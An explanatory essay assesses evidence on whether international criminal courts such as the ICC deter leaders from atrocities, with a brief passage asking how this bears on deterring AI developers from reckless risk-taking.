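# Does the Prospect of Prosecution Deter Powerful People from Dangerous Conduct? Evidence from International Tribunals and Its Bearing on AI Developers

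## What it means for a court to deter, and which courts try leaders

International criminal courts try individuals, including heads of state, for genocide, war crimes and comparable offences. Supporters often defend these courts by arguing that leaders who expect a trial will commit fewer crimes. For example, a president facing a rebellion can shell the towns that shelter the rebels or negotiate, and he knows that judges abroad may one day examine his choice. In *The deterrent effect of the ICC on the commission of international crimes*, Grono and de Courcy Wheeler (2012) list possible prosecution among the things such a leader weighs, along with his chances of military success, opposition at home, money and sanctions. Writing for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, they thought the prospect of prosecution would never determine the choice alone and would mainly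 influence leaders who could still hope to keep power without committing crimes.

Such decisions occasionally become public. The political scientist Dancy (2024) recounts in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* that in 2019 Israel's foreign minister confirmed that Benjamin Netanyahu had held off demolishing Khan al-Ahmar, a Bedouin village, out of worry about the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague. The story is only suggestive, because a minister explaining an awkward delay may have his own reasons for blaming a foreign court.

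### Deterrence, prevention, expression, incapacitation

Deterrence means refraining from an act for fear of punishment or another bad consequence. Prevention is broader and covers any reduction in crime that a court causes, through fear or other means.

Suppose a court jails a militia commander for using child soldiers. He cannot recruit anyone while he is in prison, which is incapacitation. A commander in the next province reads about the sentence and sends his own child recruits home because he fears being jailed too, which is deterrence. Elsewhere nobody fears the court, but the trial persuades village elders that arming twelve-year-olds is shameful, and they stop handing boys over. Dancy calls this expression, meaning that a court's public condemnation changes norms, and the norms change behaviour. All three are forms of prevention, and a researcher who only counted child soldiers could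 not separate their effects.

Dancy complains that most earlier research conflates deterrence with prevention. Officials also conflate them. He points out that the word "deterrence" appears nowhere in the founding statutes of the ICC or of the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The preamble to the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2021), the ICC's founding treaty, commits member states to ending impunity "and thus to contribute to the prevention of such crimes", goals a court could meet without frightening anyone.

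Deterrence also differs by audience. Specific deterrence is aimed at people whom a court has already punished, targeted deterrence at groups at high risk of offending, and general deterrence at everyone else. The evidence for specific deterrence is poor. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin concludes from his reviews that prison leaves later offending unchanged or makes it slightly worse, compared with penalties such as probation. Grono and de Courcy Wheeler also expect little specific deterrence among leaders, since a ruler who has already committed atrocities may see prosecution as a threat to his survival and become less willing to yield.

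Boston's Operation Ceasefire is the best-known attempt at targeted deterrence. Police called the city's youth gangs to meetings and warned them that the whole gang would face every available legal penalty for any serious violence. Other cities copied the method, including High Point, North Carolina, where early reports described very large effects but later assessments found much smaller ones.

### The arithmetic of a threat

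The standard model of deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who published it in 1968. A threat deters a person when

p × C > G

where p is the probability of punishment as that person perceives it, C is what the punishment would cost him, and G is what he expects to gain from the act. Suppose a ruler would give ten years of his freedom to stay in office, and the likely sentence is thirty years. He holds back only if he thinks the chance of serving it is better than one in three. Cut the sentence to fifteen years and the chance has to exceed two in three.

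Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, build their theory of the ICC on this model but read C broadly. They use "prosecutorial deterrence" for fear of the legal penalty and "social deterrence" for fear of the informal costs of being seen to break the law, such as lost legitimacy. G needs the same care, because Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object that the classical theory leaves out the costs and rewards of obeying the law. A president who expects to lose both a fair election and his liberty has much more to gain from terrorising voters than one who would win.

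The probability p is the product of four probabilities, which Nagin lists as the chance of arrest, of prosecution after arrest, of conviction after prosecution and of a penalty after conviction. If each is 50 percent, p is about 6 percent. Ordinary offenders seem to respond only to much higher risks. The psychologist Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites an estimate that a risk below roughly 30 percent has little or no influence on behaviour. That estimate is rough and is not based on heads of state. Still, punishment by an international court usually depends on a long chain of uncertain steps, and sceptics of tribunals emphasise this.

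Deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, which can differ greatly from the actual risk. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell at first, then returned to their old level once drivers realised that the police were still unlikely to catch them.

### Why certainty counts for more than severity

Certainty is the probability that a penalty follows the offence, severity is how heavy the penalty is, and swiftness (criminologists also say "celerity") is how soon it comes. In the simplest version of the model, only the product of certainty and severity matters, which Durlauf and Nagin write as pL, probability times length of sentence. A one-in-ten chance of twenty years and an even chance of four years both come to two expected years, so the model predicts that they deter equally, but people do not appear to behave that way.

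Nagin's review covers several careful tests of whether harsher sentences deter crime, and most found little sign that they do. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer prison terms for armed felons than state law provided. Raphael and Ludwig compared the city's gun homicides with those of similar cities and found no apparent effect. Lee and McCrary tested whether offending in Florida drops at age 18, when offenders move from juvenile to adult courts, and found a drop too small to distinguish from zero. California's "three strikes" law did deter some crime, but only by threatening a very long sentence. Helland and Tabarrok found arrest rates about 20 percent lower among people whose next serious conviction could bring 25 years or more than among similar people with one strike fewer.

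Changes in the risk of being caught have a larger effect on crime. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire police force of occupied Denmark, and robbery immediately rose sharply. Fraud rose much less, so this evidence may apply less to executives. When terror alerts put extra police around the National Mall in Washington, crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime addresses cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 percent.

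Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters, but he makes no such claim for the certainty of conviction or prison, because nearly all of this evidence concerns the chance of being caught. Part of the explanation may be that an arrested person loses standing, friends and work, whatever the judge later decides. Another reason, according to the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. If the same holds for leaders, an arrest would have much of a sentence's deterrent effect before any verdict. It is harder to say whether a warrant deters without an arrest.

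To deter people, being caught must still lead to something unpleasant. In a randomised trial of people who had not paid court fines, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells".

Tyler ranks certainty first, swiftness second and severity last, but the evidence for placing swiftness second is thin. Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023) note in *Classical deterrence theory revisited* that empirical studies rarely include swiftness and that none before theirs had analysed all three factors in one model. Nagin doubts that theory even predicts whether swifter punishment deters more or less, since a person facing prison may prefer to get it over with. Mears and Stafford point out that every punishment has some degree of all three, so studying one alone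 can mislead. Severity might have almost no effect while certainty is low and more effect once certainty rises. If so, the long sentences international courts impose may deter little, because the odds of arrest are poor.

The effects are also modest. In one study that Tyler cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. But he reports that deterrence works better on crimes committed for economic gain than on crimes of passion, and a planned military campaign is probably more like the former.

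### From Nuremberg to The Hague

The Allied powers set up the Nuremberg tribunal in 1945 to judge the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany. The encyclopedia entry *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* treats the tribunal as the first successful international court after proposals going back to the mid-nineteenth century. Nearly all the defendants were already prisoners when the trial opened, an advantage later courts have rarely had.

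In 1993 the UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) while the war there was still going on, so its record is a test of whether a court can deter crimes during a war. In its first annual report, the tribunal said it was intended to be "a powerful deterrent to all parties". In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces massacred thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. Dancy reads the research as showing that the tribunal eventually had a more diffuse deterrent effect, mostly after the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević fell from power in 2000.

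The Security Council set up the Rwanda tribunal in November 1994, after that year's genocide had ended, so it could influence only later conduct. Some researchers conclude from surveys and interviews that it had some deterrent effect. Dancy adds a weaker reading, that people at least perceive it as having had one.

The ICC began work in 2002. Because it is permanent, it can threaten prosecution before a crime is committed. It has jurisdiction over genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and Article 27 of its statute exempts no official, not even a head of state. Its position has weakened this year, and a leader estimating p will have noticed. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, reported in September that the United States had sanctioned a dozen of the court's staff and was pressing its 125 member states to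 leave, that five had announced withdrawal within a year, and that the court had ousted its own chief prosecutor. Nauru and Tajikistan have since joined them, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026).

### How a case reaches judgment at the ICC

The court normally gets jurisdiction when a state ratifies the Rome Statute. That state accepts the court's authority over the listed crimes on its territory and by its nationals anywhere. The court can therefore try citizens of non-member states for crimes they commit inside a member state. The Security Council can also refer a situation in a country that never joined, as it did with Darfur and Libya. The court has no jurisdiction over acts committed before 1 July 2002.

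*The crimes*, an ICC guide for the public, describes how a case begins. In a preliminary examination, the prosecutor asks whether there is enough evidence of sufficiently grave crimes, whether national proceedings are under way, and whether an investigation would serve justice and the victims. A prosecutor acting without a referral from a state or the Security Council also needs judges to authorise the investigation. Once the investigation has identified a suspect, the prosecutor asks judges for an arrest warrant or a summons.

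The court has no police, so it relies on member states to arrest suspects, and it cannot hold a trial without the accused. If the suspect arrives, pre-trial judges decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. Bradfield (2026) counts 22 of 26 accused who have passed this stage. Three trial judges then hear the case, and the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum sentence is 30 years, or life in exceptional cases, and both sides can appeal. Jo and Simmons expect investigations, indictments and above all successful prosecutions to make other potential offenders raise their estimate of the risk they face.

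The court acts only where national courts do not, a rule known as complementarity. Under Article 17, the judges must turn a case away if a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, or has investigated it and genuinely decided against charges. They may find a state unwilling to carry out genuine proceedings if its proceedings shield the suspect, drag on without justification or lack independence, and unable to do so if its justice system has collapsed.

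This legally limits the ICC's power, but it may add to deterrence, because a government that wants to avoid an ICC case has a reason to prosecute at home. Jo and Simmons point to legal reforms in Guinea, Colombia and Georgia after preliminary examinations began there, and to a 2010 Ugandan law that lets the country's High Court try international crimes. A commander in such a country has to consider both the ICC and the national courts, which, unlike the ICC, have police to make arrests.

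### Intended atrocity and reckless risk-taking

These courts deal almost entirely with intended harm. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. The accused must mean to cause the consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", not merely that it might.

Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm without intending the harm. A general who opens a dam to drown the valley below intends the deaths. A minister is reckless if he keeps a cracked dam in service to save money after engineers have warned him of a one-in-twenty chance of collapse. He would not ordinarily be liable under Article 30, even if thousands drowned. The statute comes closest to covering recklessness in Article 28. A civilian superior can be liable for subordinates' crimes if he consciously disregarded information that clearly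 indicated them, and a military commander can be liable if he should have known about them. In both cases, a subordinate must have committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.

The calculation is also different when the conduct only risks harm. If the law punishes only after harm has happened, the probability of punishment, p, has to include the chance of the harm. Suppose the engineers put the chance of a collapse at one in twenty, and the minister would face an even chance of conviction after one. His risk of punishment today is then one in forty, and he may well think the engineers exaggerate. But he does not want the flood, and repairs would bring him only some expense and embarrassment, whereas the general would have to give up his plan. A much smaller fear of punishment might therefore be enough to make the minister order the repairs.

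People now ask whether the prospect of prosecution would deter AI developers because a few identifiable executives decide how much risk to take with systems that several of them have publicly called potentially catastrophic. These executives are far more like government ministers than generals, but most of the evidence on tribunals concerns generals.

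## The argument that leaders have little reason to fear prosecution

Most sceptics accept the standard model, in which a threat deters when p × C exceeds G. They think that for the leaders who commit atrocities the product is tiny and G is enormous. The case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An international court will probably never try the leader.
2. If it does, the sentence will be mild beside the risks he already runs, such as a coup, execution or defeat in war.
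3. The sentence lies many years in the future.
4. Atrocities often help him to keep power and stay alive.
5. A rational leader will therefore disregard the court.

The American law professors Ku and Nzelibe (2006) make this case at length in *Do International Criminal Tribunals Deter or Exacerbate Humanitarian Atrocities?* None of the premises is unreasonable. But the conclusion holds only if leaders' other incentives far outweigh the risk of prosecution, because even a small added risk can change the mind of someone who was nearly undecided.

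### Who would make the arrest

Ku and Nzelibe support the first premise with figures from the Rwanda tribunal. By late 2005 it had tried 26 people and expected to complete 65 to 70 trials, while Rwanda's government had at one point claimed that there were 130,000 offenders. The expected total is about one trial for every 2,000 offenders, or 0.05 percent (the article gives 0.005 percent, apparently by mistake). They estimate that someone who commits a violent crime in the United States has a 43 percent chance of arrest and conviction, though they admit that this is too high because many crimes go unreported.

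The Rwandan figure is a poor guide to a leader's risk of prosecution because the 130,000 were offenders of every rank, and a tribunal that can hold 70 trials will mostly pick organisers. If there were, hypothetically, 700 organisers, each would have about a ten percent chance of being tried.

The deeper reason for doubt is that tribunals depend on governments to make arrests. Goldsmith and Krasner (2003), in *The Limits of Idealism*, start from the historian E. H. Carr's 1939 criticism of the interwar idealists, who assumed that right-minded people could agree on abstract principles and that writing these into international law would lead nations to act more justly. Germany ignored the principles of the League of Nations, and Carr concluded that such idealism defeated itself because it left out power and interest. *The Pitfalls of International Idealism* briefly makes a similar argument and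 lists the ICC among the main examples of a new idealism that treats norms as a substitute for national capabilities.

The case of Joseph Kony, head of the rebel Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, illustrates this view. The ICC issued a warrant for him in 2005. According to a Ugandan official quoted by Ku and Nzelibe, the government asked an international peacekeeping force to arrest him, and the force answered that it had no mandate to do so. Uganda went back to peace talks.

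Still, states sometimes help a court out of self-interest. Ku and Nzelibe complain that Croatia helped the Yugoslav tribunal against Serbs but stopped once it charged Croatians, and that Congo's president stood to gain from an ICC investigation of his rivals. Their complaint also implies that a leader with powerful enemies has more to fear than a global average suggests. The first premise is most plausible for a ruler confident of staying in office.

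### What already happens to coup plotters

For the second premise, Ku and Nzelibe gathered their own data on what happens to likely perpetrators of atrocities without any international court. No list of such people exists, so they used participants in African coups as a stand-in. The political scientist Patrick McGowan had catalogued 348 successful coups, failed coups and reported plots in independent African states from 1956 to 2003. Ku and Nzelibe searched news archives and reference books for the fates of 785 participants.

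| Fate | Failed coups (279 people) | Plots (370) | Successful coups (136) | All (785) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Killed, executed or died in prison | 35% | 32% | 1% | 28% |
| Imprisoned | 22% | 24% | 0% | 19% |
| Exiled or tried in absentia | 5% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Arrested, outcome unclear | 16% | 21% | 0% | 16% |

In the Democratic Republic of Congo, 57 percent of participants died and another 13 percent went to prison. The article also reports that 100 percent of participants in failed coups there died, but its tables list only one failed coup.

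Holding office was dangerous too. Ku and Nzelibe cite John Wiseman's study of 485 people who became political leaders in Africa before 1991. About 18 percent died by violence linked to their politics, and another 42 percent were imprisoned, exiled or both. Leaders who took power in coups were also at risk. Samuel Doe in Liberia and Thomas Sankara in Burkina Faso both seized power and were later killed by other plotters.

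Ku and Nzelibe conclude that leaders in weak states already face punishments that are more likely and more severe than imprisonment in The Hague, so the court is a weak substitute for existing threats. They therefore reject the claim, common among supporters of the courts, that these leaders live in a "culture of impunity". In their analogy, a burglar faces a 50 percent chance of violent revenge from his victims, so a 20 percent chance of a one-year sentence, or less than three months on average, adds little to his fears.

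They also conclude that people who plot coups despite such odds must be unusually tolerant of risk. Their example is Charles Taylor of Liberia, who stole from his own government, escaped from custody in the United States and led a rebellion against Doe. As president, he intervened in two wars in neighbouring countries while rebels closed in on his capital.

The data have several weaknesses, which Ku and Nzelibe partly acknowledge. They call the study descriptive and say it cannot show that offenders never respond to threats of prosecution. They recorded the worst outcome when participants in the same event met different fates, which makes the risks look higher than they were for most participants. They also left out what happened to successful plotters later, which makes the risks look lower.

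The sample also includes only people who attempted coups, so it leaves out anyone who considered one but was deterred by fear of punishment. Ku and Nzelibe argue that if punishment deterred coups, there would be fewer of them where plotters die most often, and they find no sign of this. But governments that have faced many coups may well punish plotters more harshly, so the comparison shows little about deterrence.

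A more basic problem is that most of these people suffered for losing a struggle for power, not for committing atrocities. Suppose a colonel faces a 35 percent chance of death if his coup fails, whether or not his men shoot civilians. That risk gives him a strong reason not to attempt the coup, but no reason to spare the civilians. A court that punishes the shooting may be the only thing that makes it riskier for him than restraint. Ku and Nzelibe anticipate this objection and reply that perpetrators of atrocities probably face risks as great as coup plotters do. That may be true of their total risk, but it doesn't show that committing atrocities increases it.

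This only partly answers the argument against the court. If shooting civilians makes the coup more likely to succeed, the colonel's fear of death gives him a reason to shoot them.

### How little twenty years can weigh

This example uses invented numbers to show the sizes involved. A ruler believes there is a 2 percent chance that an international court will send him to prison for 20 years. His expected sentence is 0.4 years, or about 21 weeks. If the sentence would begin ten years from now and he discounts the future at 10 percent a year, he divides by 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6, which makes the threat equivalent to about eight weeks in prison starting today.

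Suppose he otherwise expects to live another 25 years and thinks a year in prison as bad as a year of life lost. A massacre that lowers his chance of being killed now by one percentage point gains him a quarter of a year, or 13 weeks, which is more than the court threatens to take away. The break-even point is about 0.6 of a percentage point, far too small a difference for anyone to estimate in the middle of a war. (Discounting each year of prison and of life separately is more exact, but it only moves the point to 0.7.)

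Delay affects the break-even point less than the chance of prison does. Without discounting, the break-even point would still be only 1.6 percentage points. If the ruler instead put the chance of prison at 30 percent, roughly the level below which ordinary offenders seem to take little notice of the risk, the break-even point would rise to about 9 points even with the ten-year delay. The sceptical argument therefore depends much more on the first and fourth premises than on the third.

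The fourth premise is true of some atrocities. Kony's army was small and had no modern equipment, yet it held off a Ugandan army of 60,000, partly because mutilations and abductions had terrified the population. Eight weeks would hardly have deterred him. But Ku and Nzelibe report that in some places during the same war, corrupt and disorganised government troops became the main danger to civilians. Robberies by drunken soldiers are unlikely to have helped their generals survive. A general who merely tolerates such crimes could often stop some of them without giving up much, so a small risk of prosecution might be enough to make him act.

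Cronin-Furman (2013), in *Managing expectations*, is also sceptical about how much international trials will deter. This scepticism seems right for leaders who order killings because they need them, but less clearly right for leaders who let killings happen.

Atrocities are concentrated in weak states, even though punishment there may already be harsh. Ku and Nzelibe suggest that this is because leaders in those states have more opportunity to commit them. Leaders in stable states may be just as willing, but strong police forces, a free press and accountable institutions stop them from raising private armies. On this view, it would be better to strengthen those institutions than to threaten individuals with punishment. Ku and Nzelibe concede that they lack the evidence to say how much of the difference is due to opportunity and how much to willingness. Even if opportunity explains most of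 it, a threat could still influence leaders who have the opportunity.

### A court that arrests nobody

Gilligan (2006), in *Is Enforcement Necessary for Effectiveness?*, accepts the sceptics' strongest points by modelling a court that has no power to arrest anyone, and finds that such a court may still deter some atrocities "at the margin". The thesis *The Effects and the Effectiveness of the International Criminal Court* explains the reasoning behind this result.

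A leader who has committed atrocities can hold on to power, ask a foreign state for asylum, or surrender to the court. He would go unpunished in asylum, the court would imprison him, and opponents who overthrew him would punish him more severely. The foreign state wants him out of power and does not care how he leaves.

Invented values can illustrate this: 10 for keeping power, 0 for asylum, −30 for surrender and −100 for overthrow. If s is the leader's chance of surviving in office, staying is worth 10s − 100(1 − s).

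| Chance of surviving in office | Value of staying | Without the court | With the court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | +4.5 | He stays | He stays |
| 80% | −12 | He gets asylum | He gets asylum |
| 50% | −45 | He gets asylum | The foreign state refuses, and he surrenders |

The court changes only the last row. Without it, the foreign state could not credibly refuse the leader asylum, because he would then have stayed in power. With the court, the state can refuse, since it knows he would rather surrender than stay, so he can no longer leave power unpunished. A leader deciding whether to commit atrocities cannot rule out ending up in that position, which makes atrocities slightly less appealing. Nobody stays in power longer, because a leader with an 80 percent chance still gets asylum. The mild sentence, which sceptics count against the court, makes surrender attractive.

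The deterrent effect depends on why foreign governments offer asylum. In *Fuzzy Logic* (2008), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter questioned whether they do it to remove murderous leaders. She asked why, if that were their aim, they would wait until a leader was about to fall anyway. She suggested that they may offer asylum simply because heads of government know one another. Malaysia had just offered exile to Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, and she doubted that an ICC indictment would have made any difference. If she is right, the leader in the last row still gets asylum and the deterrent effect disappears.

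Kim (2024) argues that rebel leaders now have fewer countries where they can take refuge, because they avoid those where foreign or international courts could reach them.

Ku and Nzelibe object that international pressure makes every promise of asylum unreliable. Nigeria took in Taylor in 2003 and gave him up in 2006. A leader with an 80 percent chance of survival may remember this, distrust an offer of asylum and stay in power, contrary to Gilligan's finding that the court prolongs nobody's rule. But a leader who cannot rely on asylum also has more reason to avoid atrocities in the first place. Adding the objection to Gilligan's model therefore makes the court more harmful, because some leaders stay in power, but also a stronger deterrent.

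The thesis also points out that Gilligan treats a leader's chance of survival as fixed, even though the ICC prosecutes rebels too. If rebels hold back for fear of prosecution, leaders may become harder to overthrow, and fewer of them will then be desperate enough to surrender.

Ritter and Wolford (2012), in *Bargaining and the effectiveness of international criminal regimes*, consider whether a court could persuade more suspects to surrender by bargaining with them before arrest. According to the thesis, they found that leniency brings in more suspects but also encourages more crime.

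### One more slice of cheese

The philosopher Jakob Holtermann replied to the sceptics in 2010 with the "slice of cheese" argument. Safety engineers compare protective measures to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but a stack of them stops more than any single slice. Holtermann sees the ICC as one slice among several, alongside national courts, sanctions and the threat of military force. In his view, the court is worth having if it stops some atrocities that the other measures would miss, even if it doesn't stop most.

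Snyder and Vinjamuri wrote in *Trials and Errors* that recent tribunals had "utterly failed to deter subsequent abuses" in the former Yugoslavia and Central Africa. Atrocities did continue there, but this doesn't show that the tribunals deterred nobody. Atrocities would also have continued if the tribunals had deterred one commander in ten.

*Can the International Criminal Court Succeed?* (Ford 2020) gives a reason to value even a small preventive effect. Ford ranks a court's goals by multiplying the benefit of each by the chance of achieving it, and prevention comes first because atrocities do so much damage. He also believes, based on recent statistical studies, that the ICC already reduces violence.

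The cheese argument assumes that a new threat of punishment leaves the existing ones in place, which is not always true. After the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, Libya and the ICC both wanted to try his son Saif al-Islam. A Libyan court could have sentenced him to death, but the ICC has no death penalty, so an ICC takeover of the case would have replaced a harsher threat with a milder one. A new threat could also strengthen existing ones, since some governments have strengthened their own courts to keep the ICC out.

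Ku and Nzelibe write that any effect of an extra sanction is likely to be "marginal", which is close to what Gilligan says. The two sides disagree more about whether the effect is large enough to justify the harm the court may do than about whether the court deters anyone.

### Too weak to deter, strong enough to prolong wars?

Many sceptics also argue that indicted leaders keep fighting because they are afraid to give up power. Jo and Simmons reply that a court can hardly be both too weak to deter leaders and strong enough to prolong wars. But a court could fail to deter a leader at one time and prolong a war at another.

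Suppose the ruler's 2 percent chance of prison combines a 5 percent chance that the court ever charges him with a 40 percent chance that he goes to prison if he is charged and then leaves office. Before the crimes, his expected sentence is 2 percent of 20 years, or 0.4 years, without discounting. Once he has been charged, his expected sentence if he leaves office is 40 percent of 20 years, or eight years. The threat is now twenty times larger, although the court has not changed, and it is also more immediate. It could therefore keep him from retiring even if it was too small to prevent a massacre.

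The remark still has some force. A ruler who thinks ahead will see from the start that a warrant could trap him in office, and he should count that as a reason not to commit the massacre. If he is rational and knows the odds, a court that would do him serious harm later must therefore deter him a little now, by an amount that depends on the 5 percent figure.

Prosecution can also affect different people in different ways. An indicted president may cling to power while an uncharged general in the next country decides that a massacre is not worth the risk. Ku and Nzelibe themselves cite the writer Samantha Power's account of Musa Hilal, who coordinated a militia in Darfur. After the US government named him as a potential suspect, he moved to the capital, sought out journalists and told Power, "I do not belong at the Hague." He was evidently worried, although the account does not show that he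 ordered fewer attacks.

Ku and Nzelibe think that the threat of an international trial adds to deterrence mainly for a leader who is too important for anyone at home to punish. They also expect that prosecuting the same leader would do harm by wrecking peace negotiations, and they judge the harm to be greater for two reasons. The first is that such leaders already ignore harsher punishments, but by Ku and Nzelibe's own description this leader is unlikely to face those punishments. The second is that he may gain so much from atrocities that a remote risk of trial makes no difference. This reason is sound for a leader like Kony, but much weaker for one who could keep power without the killings.

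## What the cross-country statistics show

Political scientists have studied how many leaders resemble Kony and how many could keep power without the killings. They have compared states that joined the ICC with states that did not, and periods when the court was busy with periods when it was not.

Researchers cannot count the massacres that a court deterred, so they must estimate how many civilians would have died without the court and subtract the number who did die. Even the count of actual deaths is rough. The usual measure is one-sided violence, meaning the intentional killing of civilians by a government or organised armed group, and it comes from a dataset that Uppsala University compiles from media reports. It leaves out civilians who die in crossfire. It also leaves out any government or group that kills fewer than about 25 civilians in a year, so a study can record zero deaths for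 a government that murders twenty villagers a year.

### Two ways to credit the court by mistake

Suppose reformers replace a dictator, fire the most brutal generals and join the ICC in the same year, and killings drop from 200 a year to 50. Killings would have dropped even if the country had not joined, but a researcher who compares members with non-members will credit the court. This is a selection effect, in which joining seems to have an effect that it doesn't have, because those who join already differed from the rest.

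Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, followed 189 countries quarter by quarter from 1998 to 2007 and estimated how likely each was to ratify the court's statute if it had not yet done so. Compared with autocracies that had no recent civil war, democracies with no recent civil war were about 12.6 times as likely to ratify, and autocracies with a recent civil war were 2.8 times as likely. Democracies with a recent civil war were 0.37 times as likely as the same baseline group.

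The ICC attracted both the states that least needed it and some of the most dangerous. Simmons and Danner explain the second group with the theory of credible commitments. A government that wants to end a civil war has to convince its enemies that it won't resume the atrocities, and its own courts are too weak to make that promise believable. Joining the ICC makes the promise more believable because it exposes the government's own officials to prosecution if they break it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the statistical problem worse, because it implies that these governments already wanted less violence when they joined.

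The effect of investigations is hard to measure for a different reason. Prosecutors have good reason to open them after unusually bad years, and killings tend to fall after such years anyway. Suppose chance alone determines whether a country has 100, 300 or 500 killings in a given year, each with equal probability, and the ICC prosecutor opens an investigation after a year with 500. The following year will have 300 killings on average, a fall of 40 percent, even if the investigation deters nobody. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any before-and-after comparison that starts from an unusually bad year.

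Ford reports a simple before-and-after count by Dancy covering nine countries that the ICC prosecutor had examined or investigated. After the court stepped in, killing of civilians fell in four countries, rose in two and showed no trend in three. Chance alone might produce results about as good. A more convincing test would compare each of these countries with one that had an equally deadly year but no involvement by the ICC prosecutor.

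### Governments that joined killed fewer civilians

Jo and Simmons restricted their sample to countries that had experienced at least one civil war since 1945, which excluded most of the peaceful democracies that joined at no risk to themselves. They followed the remaining 101 states and 264 rebel groups from 1989 to 2011, covering thirteen years before the ICC opened and ten years after. By the end, 52 of the states had ratified the Rome Statute.

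The outcome measured was the number of civilians a government intentionally killed in a year, which is usually zero. Governments killed civilians in 27 percent of civil-war years and 3 percent of other years, or about one country-year in ten overall. The estimates therefore depend on roughly 230 of the 2,264 country-years.

They used a regression for counts, in which each coefficient b converts into a percentage by the formula

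percentage change = 100 × (eᵇ − 1)

Jo and Simmons estimated a coefficient of −0.632 for ratification, which multiplies the expected number of civilians a government kills by about 0.53 (e^−0.632). A government expected to kill 100 civilians in a year without ratifying would be expected to kill about 53 if it had ratified and was otherwise the same. They adjusted for regime type, the rule of law, whether a civil war was under way and how many civilians the rebels were killing.

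They also measured how active the court was by counting the preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants that the prosecutor announced anywhere in the world, averaged over three years. Government killing was 43 percent lower for each additional action a year. Their third measure was domestic law, which they scored from 0 (no statute on international crimes) to 3 (a substantially reformed statute). Killing was 39 percent lower for each step up.

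These are very large effects. In the experiment described earlier, doubling police patrols cut calls about crime by at most 13 percent. It would be surprising if a court without police, which had sought to arrest a few dozen people in a decade, cut killing by 47 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a president can end a campaign of killing with one order, a power no police chief has over burglary. Still, it gives us reason to suspect that hidden reform accounts for part of the figure.

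The estimate is also imprecise. The standard error Jo and Simmons report for ratification gives a 95 percent confidence interval of an 11 to 68 percent reduction. When they put ratification, court activity and domestic law into one model, the estimated reduction from ratification shrank to 38 percent. It narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, because chance alone would produce so large a result slightly more than 5 percent of the time. Some shrinkage is expected, since joining the court encourages states to reform their laws and the effect of those reforms is estimated separately in the combined model.

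The estimate of 0.57 for court activity is weak evidence that new ICC warrants restrain governments around the world. The count of ICC actions is worldwide, so it is the same for every country in a given year. The models also include a separate adjustment for each year, and a full set of these adjustments would absorb anything that is the same everywhere in that year. The estimate must therefore come from comparing the few years for which the software dropped the adjustment.

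### Aid, local campaigners and the attempts to rule out selection

The effect of ratification varied with a country's exposure to pressure from aid donors. Jo and Simmons measured this "aid pressure" by multiplying the economic aid a country received by its coverage in the *New York Times*, on the theory that donors care more about abuses they read about. Higher aid pressure was associated with less killing among states that had ratified, but made almost no difference among the others. At zero aid pressure, ratification had no detectable effect.

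The pattern was similar for human rights organisations. In states that had ratified, each additional organisation was associated with three to six fewer civilians killed per year, while in other states there was almost no association. This interaction was only marginally significant, and the interaction with aid was much stronger statistically.

The data on aid and on human rights organisations are both incomplete. The source for aid ends in 2004, only two years after the ICC opened, and the source for human rights organisations covers 1998 to 2007. Jo and Simmons filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which estimates missing values from the values present. Imputation is a respectable technique, but here it apparently had to supply the aid figures for most of the years in which the ICC existed. Donors may well give the court its force, but these figures are weak evidence that they do.

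Jo and Simmons tried several ways to correct for selection. They added an indicator of a country's prior preference for peace, based on peacekeepers and amnesties, and another of its prior preference for justice, based on human rights trials and truth commissions. A record of trials and truth commissions was associated with less killing, and a record of peacekeepers and amnesties with more, perhaps because peacekeepers go where the killing is. The estimate for ratification changed only slightly, to about 40 percent, and was again only marginally significant. The estimate for domestic legal reform was no longer significant.

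Jo and Simmons also used matching: they sorted country-years into groups with similar recorded characteristics, then compared ratifiers with non-ratifiers within each group. The results were similar to those of the main models. But matching cannot adjust for differences that no dataset records, such as a new president's private decision to restrain the army, and Jo and Simmons acknowledge that it does not completely solve this problem.

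A third check, in their online appendix, uses instrumental variables. This requires a factor that influences whether a state joins the ICC but has no other connection with how many civilians its government kills. If states with that factor join less often and also kill more, selection can't easily explain the difference. Good factors of this kind, called instruments, are hard to find, as the Simmons and Danner study discussed below illustrates.

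The fall in killing probably isn't due to wars becoming milder everywhere. Jo and Simmons found only a slight downward trend in battle deaths over the period, and their results held when they adjusted for it.

### The error in the data on rebels

Jo and Simmons also originally reported that ICC activity restrained rebels. Each additional ICC action per year was associated with 17 percent fewer civilians killed by a rebel group, although ratification and domestic law made no detectable difference. The political scientist Michael Broache then found duplicate observations in the rebel data, and Jo and Simmons published a correction in 2017. Removing the duplicates, which made up more than a third of the rebel data, reduced the number of observations from 2,196 to 1,396. The error did not affect the figures for governments.

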